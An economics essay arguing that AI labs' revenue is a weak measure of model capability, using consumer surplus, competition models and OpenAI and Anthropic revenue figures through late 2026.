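# Consumer surplus versus revenue as evidence about AI capability progress

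## What revenue, consumer surplus, GDP and capability measure

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train large AI models and sell access to them. A lab's revenue is what customers pay it, and forecasters and policymakers often read revenue as a sign of capability. Capability here means what a model can do, as shown by tests and completed work, regardless of what anyone pays for it.

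A lab's revenue can be read as evidence of what its models can do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that firms would pay enormous sums for software that could do a knowledge worker's job, so modest revenue is a sign that the software cannot do it. High revenue can likewise be read as a sign of real ability, because customers would not pay so much for tools of little use. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, calls revenue "a real-world handle" on usefulness and tracks its growth for clues to where AI is heading.

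Economists have known for well over a century that payments for a product need not rise and fall with its benefit to buyers. Both readings assume that they roughly do.

### Willingness to pay and consumer surplus

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for a good rather than go without it. Most buyers pay less than that, and the difference is their consumer surplus. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) gives the example of a buyer who would pay 20 shillings for his first pound of tea in a year, 14 for the second, and 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 for the next five. Tea sells at 2 shillings a pound, so he buys seven pounds. He pays 14 shillings for tea that is worth 59 shillings to him, which leaves a consumer surplus of 45 shillings. Someone who knew only the shop's revenue of 14 shillings could not work out the 59.

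Marshall applied the same reasoning to tea and salt. People spend more on tea, although they would miss salt far more if it vanished. Salt is so cheap that everyone already buys nearly as much as they want, so one more pound would be worth very little to them. The price of salt reflects the value of the last pound people buy, not the total benefit they get from salt.

A demand curve extends the tea buyer's list to a whole market, showing how much buyers would purchase at each possible price. Consumer surplus is the area under that curve and above the price. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI model, this is mostly the cost of the computing needed to run it, since the lab has already paid for training. An economics textbook from Macmillan defines producer surplus as the difference between the price a seller receives and its marginal cost. A seller can have a large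 producer surplus and still lose money, because producer surplus excludes development costs.

Total value is buyers' spending plus their consumer surplus, which comes to 59 shillings in Marshall's tea example. The captured share is the seller's revenue divided by total value, or about 24% in that example.

### One product at two prices

Suppose people buy Q = 100 − p units of a product when its price is p. The product stays the same as the price changes. The table gives the results at four prices.

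| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Total value | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 50 | 950 | 95% |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 67% |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 4,050 | 4,950 | 18% |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |

When the price falls from 50 to 10, as it might after a rival releases an equally good product, revenue drops by 64%, from 2,500 to 900, but total value rises by 32%, from 3,750 to 4,950. Existing buyers save 40 on each of their 50 units, which transfers 2,000 from the seller to them. The lower price also leads to sales of 40 more units, whose buyers spend 400 and gain 800 in surplus. Someone who looked only at the seller's revenue might conclude that the product had got worse.

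The table also has two rows with revenue of 900. At a price of 90, the product is worth a lot to a few buyers, and the seller captures nearly all of that value. At a price of 10, the product creates more than five times as much value, and the seller captures less than a fifth of it. Someone who knows only the revenue cannot tell which of these markets it came from. With this demand curve, the seller's share of the value is 2p / (100 + p), so it depends only on the price and falls towards zero as the price does.

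Suppose the marginal cost is 10 per unit. At a price of 50, the seller's producer surplus is 40 on each of 50 units, or 2,000. At a price of 10, producer surplus is zero, although revenue is still 900 and the captured share is still 18%. The captured share therefore differs from the profit share, which is the innovator's extra profit divided by the whole social gain from an innovation. Revenue includes money the seller spends on computing, so the profit share is usually smaller. If the 2,000 were all extra profit, the profit share here would be 62% at the higher price (2,000 out of a combined surplus of 3,250) and zero at the lower.

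A real demand curve is much harder to obtain than this one. Marshall warned that any list of demand prices is "highly conjectural except in the neighbourhood of the customary price", because nobody has seen what people would do at prices far from the ones they know. He also pointed out that the separate values of two goods with the same purpose do not sum to their combined value. Estimates for individual chatbots would have this problem, because a person who loses one chatbot can switch to another and is hardly worse off, while losing every chatbot at once could be a large loss.

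For goods that people already have, researchers often ask instead for willingness to accept, which is the least payment a person would take to give the good up. Someone who gives up a good also stops paying for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that respondents will already have counted that saving, so the sum they name equals their consumer surplus at the market price.

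### What enters GDP

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* gives the official American definition of GDP, which is the value of the final goods and services produced within the United States. This equals the value of everything that private industry and government produce, minus the value of the goods and services they use up in production.

GDP values most goods and services at their market prices. If American households buy the product in the example from an American seller, it adds 2,500 to GDP at a price of 50 and 900 at a price of 10. Neither figure includes the consumer surplus, which is 1,250 at the higher price and 4,050 at the lower. If firms buy the product instead, it counts as an input, and GDP rises only to the extent that they produce more for their own customers. Real GDP adjusts for price changes. If its price index captured the fall from 50 to 10,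 real GDP would reflect the rise in units sold from 50 to 90, but it would still leave out the surplus.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab works on GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), an extension of GDP. It adds estimates of consumers' gains from new and free goods, on the principle that well-being depends on the surplus goods create, which spending measures poorly.

### How labs sell their models

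Firms and software developers usually buy model use through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive answers. Labs measure this use in tokens, units of text that are each about a word long or a little shorter, and usually charge a rate per million tokens (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). The rate is higher for text the model writes than for text the customer sends (*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, 2026).

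Most individuals use the models through a chat app, on either a free tier or a monthly subscription. Employers buy a subscription for each worker. Within the limits of a flat-fee plan, an extra question costs the user nothing, so a subscriber who doubles their use sends the lab no more money. The free tier, in the bottom row of the table, gets plenty of use and may provide a great deal of value. Its users pay nothing, though a lab may earn something from advertisers. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that market transactions capture only a small part of chatbots' value to consumers.

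Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) are public, so anyone with the hardware can run them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) accordingly distinguishes a model's creator from the "inference providers" that run it for customers. When another company runs an open-weight model, customers pay that company, and the creator may get none of the money however good the model is.

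### From capability to revenue

Capability reaches a lab's accounts by a long route. The model has to be useful in a task that somebody needs done. People have to take it up, and then use it some amount. Each unit of use has a price, and some part of that price arrives at the lab. The steps after usefulness multiply together:

lab revenue = users × use per user × price per unit of use × share of customers' spending that reaches the lab

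Capability affects revenue, consumer surplus and GDP indirectly, through how useful a model is. Each of them can also change while the model stays the same.

Usefulness and capability can also change separately. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three sets of test tasks drawn from paid digital work. They expect scores to rise along with real utility, but the tasks are tidy and self-contained, so a model that did well on them might still be unable to run a whole job. A firm can close part of that gap without a better model by connecting the one it has to its files and rewriting its procedures around it. According to Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, usage inside businesses grows only as customers do this work, and the labs increasingly pay for some of it. Capability can also improve without making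 a model more useful to a particular customer. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* reports that small and mid-size models match the strongest ones on routine jobs such as sorting text or answering short questions, and fall behind mainly on multi-step reasoning, ambiguous requests and specialist subjects, so a customer whose work is all routine has little reason to pay for the stronger model.

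Adoption can grow for years after a product stops improving. Economists call this diffusion, the spread of use at a given level of capability. If twice as many people with the same tastes hear about the product in the example, revenue at a price of 50 doubles to 5,000, though the product hasn't improved. You and Bye think AI revenue would "almost certainly" keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. For a single lab, adoption also depends on its rivals. A lab can lose customers because a competitor released something better, even if its own models haven't changed.

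Usage depends on supply as well as demand. If a lab lacks the computing power to serve everyone who would pay, a new data center raises its revenue without any change to the model. Customers can lower their bills by having the lab store text they send repeatedly, or by routing easy requests to a cheaper model. Peterson counts both among the technical improvements that help users and can cut labs' income. The customer gets the same work done, but in the lab's accounts the lost revenue looks just like falling demand.

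Price depends on the seller's goals and on competition. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* suggests that labs charging a plain rate per unit are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit, a choice they could later reverse. It also models the arrival of a cheap open-source rival. Customers with little at stake switch to the rival, those with the most at stake stay with the premium product, and the established seller does best by cutting prices for those in between. The established seller then earns less from a model that is as capable as before.

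A lab's revenue also depends on how the customer's money is divided. A buyer may pay a software company that uses the lab's model in its product, or may buy through a cloud company's marketplace, which takes a fee. Peterson draws on an older argument by the economist David Teece that the profits from an invention may go to whoever controls the other things needed to bring it to market, such as factories or distribution networks. For example, a lab whose model helped find a successful medicine might earn only a few token fees, or it might collect milestone payments and royalties for years, depending on its contract, though the model's contribution to the science would be the same.

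## What AI labs' revenue figures count, and how they have grown

OpenAI made about $28 million in 2022, which included only ChatGPT's first month. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together made about $27 billion. Most reported figures are run-rates, meaning revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. A series compiled by You and Bye ends in August 2026, and later filings and press reports extend it to the end of October. The table is in billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's figures for the start of 2025 and of 2026 are the combined total minus Anthropic's.

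| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 |
| Start of 2025 | about 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| July–August 2025 | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Start of 2026 | about 21 | 9 | 30 |
| End of March 2026 | – | over 27 | 55 |
| May 2026 | – | 47 | – |
| Around August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 |
| End of September 2026 | 50 | 71 | 121 |
| End of October 2026 | – | 81 | – |

Anthropic's July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and its May 2026 figure from Fortune (2026). The October figure is from the prospectus Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing in November. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculated the September figure from the same filing. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI told its investors it ended September at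 roughly $50 billion.

The combined run-rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and another 3.5-fold by August 2026. You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double their revenue in a year. Growth has been uneven since the summer. Anthropic added about $6 billion to its run-rate over August and September, then $10 billion in October alone, so a single month is weak evidence of a change in trend.

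### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Anthropic calculates its run-rate as 13 times the last 28 days of fees from customers who pay by usage, plus 12 times a month of subscription fees. Willison (2026) quoted a Reuters Breakingviews column that gave the same formula in May, so a change of definition does not explain the growth since then. The formula magnifies anything unusual in the 28 days. If a firm ran a one-off job in late October that cost $1 million in tokens, the job would add $13 million to the run-rate, even if the firm never came back. The prospectus warns that holidays can affect the figure, and that it can include money from customers who Anthropic later finds broke its usage policies.

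Recognised revenue is the amount that accounting rules let a company record for what it delivered in a period. When a company is growing fast, its recognised revenue for a year will be far below its run-rate at the end of that year. Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, while its run-rate at the end of the year was about $9 billion.

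Growth during the year is enough to explain a gap of this size. If a run-rate grows at a constant percentage rate from A to B over a year, the year's revenue is (B − A) / ln(B / A), where ln is the natural logarithm. For Anthropic, whose run-rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion, that gives $3.6 billion. The actual figure was higher because much of the growth came early. The run-rate reached $4 billion in July, when constant growth would have put it at about $3 billion.

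OpenAI has a similar gap. 董, in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue for 2026 and a run-rate of around $70 billion by the end of the year. Smooth growth to that run-rate would have produced about $41 billion of revenue, but OpenAI grew slowly in the spring and much faster afterwards. The same report quotes Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, who compares the fixation on run-rates to studying a kindergartner's report card. He is mainly concerned with whether sales will ever justify valuations above $1 trillion. The run-rate is useful for judging how much customers use the models now because it is recent. Anthropic's run-rate also agrees with its accounts. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is $67.8 billion annualized, between its run-rates for July and September.

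Quarterly revenue, shown in the next table in billions of dollars, is the more reliable series, though it is short. The first-quarter figures are calculated from Anthropic's nine-month totals and from the 18% growth OpenAI reported for the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | OpenAI revenue | Together | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
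| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 | −1.7 | – |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 | +1.0 | −10.1 |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 | −0.6 | −10.9 |

The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss on $5 billion of computing bought under short-term agreements and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the prospectus as saying that computing on short-term agreements "currently costs significantly more" than under multi-year deals. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. OpenAI's figures are also adjusted, possibly for different items,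 so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

### Sales through cloud companies

When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, Anthropic records the full payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship (cited in Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

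In late September, Mills reported that OpenAI's run-rate was nearing $70 billion, a figure that came from an attempt to restate its sales by Anthropic's method for investors comparing the two companies. By OpenAI's usual method, the run-rate was $50 billion. (OpenAI separately expects to reach $70 billion by its usual method by the end of the year.) According to 董, technology shares fell on October 8 partly because investors who tried to restate OpenAI's figure for comparison with Anthropic's had arrived at lower estimates and worried about OpenAI's growth.

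Putting both companies on Anthropic's method would raise the September total from $121 billion to about $141 billion. If the same ratio held for the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion instead of $10 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70% to about 20%. This conversion is rough, and Bloomberg reported that investors who tried to do a proper one lacked the information. The difference in methods distorts growth rates less, provided that each company keeps its method and the share of sales through cloud partners stays about the same.

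Anthropic's method is more useful than OpenAI's for estimating what the models are worth to buyers. An estimate of total value starts from what customers spend, and a customer who pays $100 through Amazon has spent $100 however Amazon and the lab split it. OpenAI's method gives a figure closer to what the lab has left to pay for research.

### The same dollar at several layers

Adding up "AI revenue" across an industry can count the same money several times. Suppose an insurer pays $100 for a coding tool. The software company that makes the tool pays a lab $60 for tokens, the lab pays a cloud company $40 for computing, and the cloud company spends $25 on chips. The four sellers record $225 of revenue, but the insurer has spent only $100. Subtracting what each seller pays its supplier, as GDP accounting does, leaves $40, $20, $15 and $25, which add up to $100. Real chip purchases complicate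 this calculation because cloud companies buy chips years before the sales they hope to make with them.

The research newsletter Exponential View has tried to remove this double counting. You and Bye cite its estimate that the generative AI industry had a revenue run-rate of about $175 billion in June 2026 and was approaching $200 billion by August. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to account for most of the market for the strongest models. Every other company that mainly develops models, including Mistral and the Chinese labs, was below $1 billion when last reported. Adding the two labs' revenues involves little double counting, since they rarely buy from each other, but adding the revenue of a coding app built on their models would count the app's payments for tokens twice.

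### Sales below cost

When investors cover part of the cost of serving customers, even an accurate revenue figure is a poor guide to whether a technology is worth more to buyers than it costs to produce. In the earlier example, people buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 10 to supply. If the seller charges 5, it sells 95 units, takes in 475 and spends 950. The last five units are worth between 5 and 10 each to the people who buy them, which is less than they cost to produce, so society would be better off without them. Revenue is still a minimum for what all 95 units are worth to buyers, as long as they know what they are getting and spend their own money.

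A subsidy does not always raise revenue either. In the example, cutting the price from 10 to 5 reduces revenue from 900 to 475 because usage barely rises. A price cut raises revenue only if customers increase their use more than proportionally, or if it draws customers from a rival. OpenAI may have benefited from both in the third quarter, when it cut prices aggressively and its revenue still rose by almost half. It also released new models and put more effort into AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, so its accounts do not show how much the price cuts contributed.

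OpenAI's losses don't prove that it sells below cost, though they are often taken that way. By its adjusted measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. That spending covers the whole company, including research and the training of future models, so OpenAI could lose this much even if every token sold for more than it cost to serve. Anthropic's results are better evidence against a general subsidy. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, after paying for research as well as for serving customers. Some of its plans may still lose money, particularly flat-fee subscriptions for heavy users. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, says in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that he expects subscriptions to disappear as Anthropic moves towards charging by usage.

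Investors could afford to cover losses for some time. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing (a figure unrelated to its $81 billion run-rate), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI is completing a funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

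### Circular financing

Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing. Some of the money they invest comes back as payment for cloud services, which makes it hard to know how much of that demand would exist without the investment. Amazon's cloud business took in $45.98 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, but Amazon does not disclose how much came from Anthropic. The sums will grow, because by the end of September Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

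This circular funding inflates the suppliers' revenue much more than the lab's, because an investment in Anthropic is not a sale and does not count as Anthropic's revenue. Investors could still raise that revenue indirectly, by buying the lab's models for their own use partly to support the value of their stake, or by funding start-ups that spend the money on tokens. When Amazon resells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, the money comes from those customers, not from Amazon's investment.

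The number of buyers limits how much of Anthropic's revenue could be circular. More than 11,900 customers were paying it $100,000 or more by the end of September, up from about 950 a year earlier, and a few investors are unlikely to be behind most of them. Some revenue from the very largest accounts, which affect the total most, could still be circular.

### Large buyers, usage targets and switching

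Two customers each supplied about $550 million, or 12%, of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* by the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting of the prospectus. The prospectus does not name them, but some investors have guessed that they are Cursor, a coding tool, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, both of which also offer models from Anthropic's rivals. If either had moved its users to another lab's models, Anthropic could have lost more than a tenth of its revenue without any change in Claude's capabilities.

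If the guess is right, the revenue is less concentrated than it looks, because each of these accounts reflects the choices of many programmers. Anthropic has also grown so much since then that the two customers' 2025 spending, about $1.1 billion combined, would be under 2% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Their share today depends on how fast their spending has grown. Rolfes told Morningstar that more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year as of April, and that businesses supplied roughly 80% of revenue.

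Business customers bring a different problem, because the person who uses the model rarely pays for it. If an employer sets targets for AI use, staff have a reason to use more tokens whether or not the work needs them, a habit nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". Revenue from this kind of use is very weak evidence of value. Agents can have a similar but milder effect. Rolfes points out that customers now use more tokens per task, so a lab's sales can grow faster than the number of tasks its customers complete. Some of those extra tokens go to harder work that earlier models could not do, and some may be waste.

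Spending driven by targets should not last long in a firm that watches its costs. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered tokens, so a customer's cutback would lower its revenue within weeks. That revenue has risen in every quarter of 2026. Either such cuts have been small or growth elsewhere has more than offset them, and the totals can't show which.

Customers also move between labs, so one lab's revenue growth can misleadingly suggest that AI progress has slowed sharply or taken off. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Their combined revenue growth slowed more moderately, from 76% to 48%. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed OpenAI's recovery to demand for its newer models and business products. Some of that demand may have shifted from Anthropic,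 though neither company has published figures on customers who switched.

Lower prices explain only a little of Anthropic's slowdown. According to the prospectus, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Customers received the same service for less, so this part of the slowdown came from lower prices, not weaker demand.

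Many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut or cancel their spending at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, presents this as a danger to the company, which has promised suppliers far more than its customers have promised it. Rolfes describes the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The lack of contracts makes the revenue better evidence that the models are useful, because a customer with a long contract may keep paying even if it regrets signing. Thousands of firms that are free to leave have paid growing bills month after month, which is good evidence that they find the models useful. It doesn't measure how useful, and a firm could also be paying mainly because its rivals do.

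### Growth from diffusion

You and Bye describe two bursts of revenue growth that each began with a new product and then probably owed much to diffusion. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 took OpenAI from tens of millions of dollars a year to a run-rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. Coding agents seem to have set off the second burst in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue then grew faster than in any year since 2023. If many firms took until the spring or summer of 2026 to adopt those agents, some of the growth in 2026 reflects capability that already existed at the end of 2025.

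Anthropic's customer numbers are consistent with this. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, its revenue and its number of customers paying at least $100,000 both grew about 12 times, so revenue per large customer hardly changed. The product seems to have spread to new buyers, but existing customers may also have passed $100,000 by spending more, perhaps because a better model let them hand over more work. The customer count does not separate these two groups.

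You and Bye leave open whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or whether demand for AI as a whole will eventually level off. The two possibilities would look much the same while adoption is still rising. Telling them apart would require a long period without a better model from any lab, to see how much growth continued. Labs have released new models too often for that.

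## Why competition between similar models separates price from value

Suppose only one lab could do a task that is worth $10 to a user. It could charge almost $10, and if it improved its model until the result was worth $100, it could charge almost $100. In that case, revenue can be a good guide to capability. Once a second lab can do the same task, the user will pay the first lab more than the second one charges only if the first lab's model is better, so the price depends on the labs' costs and on how far apart their models are.

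### Two sellers of the same product

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked through the simplest case in 1883. Applied to AI, it has two labs selling identical models, each spending $1 to serve a task, and users buying from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $5, they share the customers. Either lab could cut its price to $4.99 and win all of them, and the other could answer with $4.98. The cuts stop at $1, because charging less would lose money on every task and charging more would lose every customer. Two sellers are enough to bring the price down to marginal cost, and adding more would not lower it further.

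Competition keeps the price at $1 whatever the task is worth to the user, as long as it is worth more than $1. If both labs improve their models so that the task is worth $100 instead of $10, revenue per task stays at $1 and the user's gain rises from $9 to $99. The labs' share of the value falls from 10% to 1%.

Better models can still raise revenue by making more tasks worth buying. A task that used to be worth 50 cents, which nobody would pay $1 for, might now be worth $5. Each extra task adds $1 to revenue and $1 to the cost of computing. At competitive prices, then, the labs' revenue is their computing bill passed on to customers:

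revenue = tasks × computing per task × cost of computing

Competition between similar models keeps the price of a task close to the cost of its computing. If users buy a billion tasks at $1 and both labs then halve the computing each task needs, the price drops to 50 cents, and revenue falls unless the number of tasks at least doubles, even though the models do the same work as before. If the labs instead release models that spend $3 of computing on a task that used to take $1, revenue per task triples, whether the better answer is worth an extra $3 to the user or an extra $300.

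In the MIT lecture slides *Static Competition*, Ellison calls Bertrand's model an "exemplifying theory", which makes extreme assumptions to show a force at work. The model assumes that the products are identical, so a tiny price difference moves every buyer. It also assumes that either firm can serve the whole market at the same cost per unit, and that the firms set prices only once. Real labs set prices repeatedly, and a lab has less reason to cut its price if it expects its rival to match the cut next week.

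Labs with similar models can also have different costs. If one lab can do a task for 60 cents and the other needs $1, the first lab charges just under $1, serves every customer and keeps almost 40 cents per task. That profit comes from cheaper computing, not a more capable model.

### A lab with a lead

Suppose one lab's output is worth $100 to the user, its rival's is worth $95, and both labs pay $1 to serve a task. The rival can't charge less than $1 without losing money, and at that price the user gains $94. To win the user, the leader must offer at least the same gain, so it can charge up to $6. Its $5 markup at that price equals the difference in value between the two models.

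| Value of leader's output | Value of rival's output | Leader's highest price | Markup | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $6 | $5 | $4 |
| $100 | $95 | $6 | $5 | $94 |
| $1,000 | $995 | $6 | $5 | $994 |
| $110 | $95 | $16 | $15 | $94 |
| $100 | $100 | $1 | $0 | $99 |

The leader earns $6 a task in each of the top three rows, although its model is a hundred times as valuable in the third row as in the first. But small changes in the gap change revenue a lot. When the value of the leader's model rises by 10%, from $100 to $110, the leader's revenue per task rises from $6 to $16. When the rival catches up, the leader's revenue per task drops by 83%, from $6 to $1, even though its model is no worse. The user's gain equals the value of the rival's output minus $1, so users gain when the second-best model improves but not when only the leader's does.

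Users in this example all value quality equally, but Ellison's slides also cover users who value it differently. Suppose that users value each point of quality at anywhere between $1 and $4, and that the two models score 20 and 19 points. The labs then do best by serving different users. The stronger model sells for $3.33 to the roughly 78% of users who value quality most, and the weaker one sells for $1.67 to the rest. If both models gain 20 points, neither price changes, though every user is at least $20 better off. If only the stronger model improves, from 20 points to 21, both markups double. The weaker lab's revenue rises by 40% even though its model hasn't improved, because the two labs now compete less directly for the same users.

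Silicon Continent's 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture* applies this reasoning to the current market. It argues that open-weight models limit what the leading labs can charge, and that most of the new value goes to users because the best models are close in ability. On this account, the labs can still make a profit, but in the table's terms, the leader's markup should stay small compared with the value of its output.

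Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tested whether an AI model's earnings depend on how it compares with its rivals. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from nearly every major lab. A new frontier model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year, although the model itself did not change. Newer models from other labs took about four fifths of the lost share, and the lab's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how the estimate treats switching between models from the same lab.

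Their theory also predicts that a model loses share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability, multiplied by the growth in its rivals' capability and by the share of the market it does not hold. Across twelve kinds of use, the typical measured rate was within a few percent of the predicted one. Frontier models lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in 29 weeks. The formula clearly failed for translation, where it predicted a decline but the data showed none.

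Labs on OpenRouter seldom changed the price of an existing model, unlike the leader in the simple example, which cuts its price as the rival catches up. Buyers instead left the model for newer ones. The lab loses share either way, but its revenue need not fall, because total spending on the platform grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. Among models still on sale after a year, the median one earned only 8% less in dollars. These buyers are also unusually free to switch, so the rates are probably too high for large firms with negotiated contracts.

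### Products that users see as different

Two models can be equally good on average and still suit different people. One programmer may prefer Claude's code, while a colleague doing the same work may prefer GPT's. Economists often describe this with a logit model, in which each buyer gives each product a score of v − αp + ε. The product's average quality is v, its price is p, α is how strongly buyers dislike paying, and ε is the buyer's taste, which varies at random. The buyer picks the product with the highest score or buys nothing.

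A lab that raises its price slightly earns more from the buyers who stay and loses its markup on the ones who leave. At its most profitable price the two effects cancel, which gives

p − c = 1 / (α(1 − s))

where c is the marginal cost and s is the lab's share of all potential buyers, between 0 and 1. Suppose that c is $1, s is 20% and α is 0.5 per dollar, meaning that a $1 price rise cuts the odds of a buyer choosing the product over any given alternative by about 39%. The markup is 1 / (0.5 × 0.8), or $2.50, and the price is $3.50. If buyers cared less about the differences between labs and α rose to 5, the markup at the same share would be 25 cents. A larger share allows a higher markup, because a price rise earns money on more existing customers and there are fewer others to win over.

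Quality enters the formula only through s. Suppose two equal labs each have 40% of potential buyers and the other 20% buy nothing. With the same α and c, each lab charges $4.33. If both models then become worth $90 more per task to every buyer, nearly everybody buys, each lab's share rises to about 50%, and the price rises to $5. Each lab's revenue per potential buyer rises by 44%, from $1.73 to $2.50, while consumer surplus per potential buyer rises from $3.22 to about $92, nearly 29 times as much.

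The markup falls as more labs compete. If equal labs serve the whole market, the markup in this example is $4 with two labs, $3 with three and $2.22 with ten, and it never drops below $2. When buyers have real preferences between products, competition alone does not bring the price down to cost.

The formula's exact numbers are uncertain because they depend on the logit model's assumption about how tastes vary. Ellison points out that in this model, markups rise by about 6.7% when a merger takes a market from five equal firms to four, whatever the industry. Other assumptions give different answers, and under some of them extra competitors even raise prices.

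### When a price cut raises revenue

Price elasticity is the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one. For example, suppose the price falls by 90% and the elasticity is constant. With an elasticity of 0.5, usage rises about 3.2-fold and revenue falls by 68%. With an elasticity of 1.5, usage rises about 32-fold and revenue more than triples.

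Whether a price cut raises revenue also depends on what rivals do. In the example with two labs at $4.33, a lab that cuts its price by 1% while the other doesn't sells about 1.3% more, so its revenue rises slightly. If the other lab matches the cut, each sells only about 0.43% more, because the only new customers are people who were buying nothing, and both labs' revenue falls. A lab that sets its price to maximize profit could always raise its revenue by cutting its price alone, because if its elasticity were below one, it could charge more, sell less, and have both higher revenue and lower costs. A price war can therefore shrink the whole industry's revenue even though each cut made sense to the lab that made it.

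Estimates for AI models are too rough to settle which case is typical. Zhang and colleagues compared models with different prices and found an elasticity of about 0.7 for the median model. That is too low for a lab that sets prices to maximize profit, and they suspect that expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would hide part of buyers' response to price. Labs' changes to their list prices gave a sensitivity of 0.87, with a plausible range from 0.36 to 1.49. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, likewise found that usage was only weakly related to price across models. That finding concerns which models people choose, so it doesn't show how much more they would use if every price fell.

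Buyers on OpenRouter took about five and a half weeks to complete half of their response to a change, so a lab's revenue could fall in the first month after a price cut even if the cut will eventually raise it.

### Scarce computing

Undercutting works only if the lab can serve the customers it wins. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, studied firms that first choose how much capacity to build and then compete on price. The outcome matches Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which firms choose quantities and the price stays above cost.

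In the earlier market, people buy 100 − p units at a price of p. If each unit of capacity costs 10 to build, two labs will each build 30 units and the price will be 40. Neither lab gains from charging 39, because it already sells everything it can produce. Neither gains from building a 31st unit, because that would lower the price to 39 and its profit from 900 to 899. The two labs' combined revenue is 2,400, compared with 900 in Bertrand's model, where the price would be 10. With five labs the price would be 25, so prices still fall as rivals enter, but gradually.

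AI labs fit this description fairly well when they must reserve computing capacity years ahead, and poorly when they can rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

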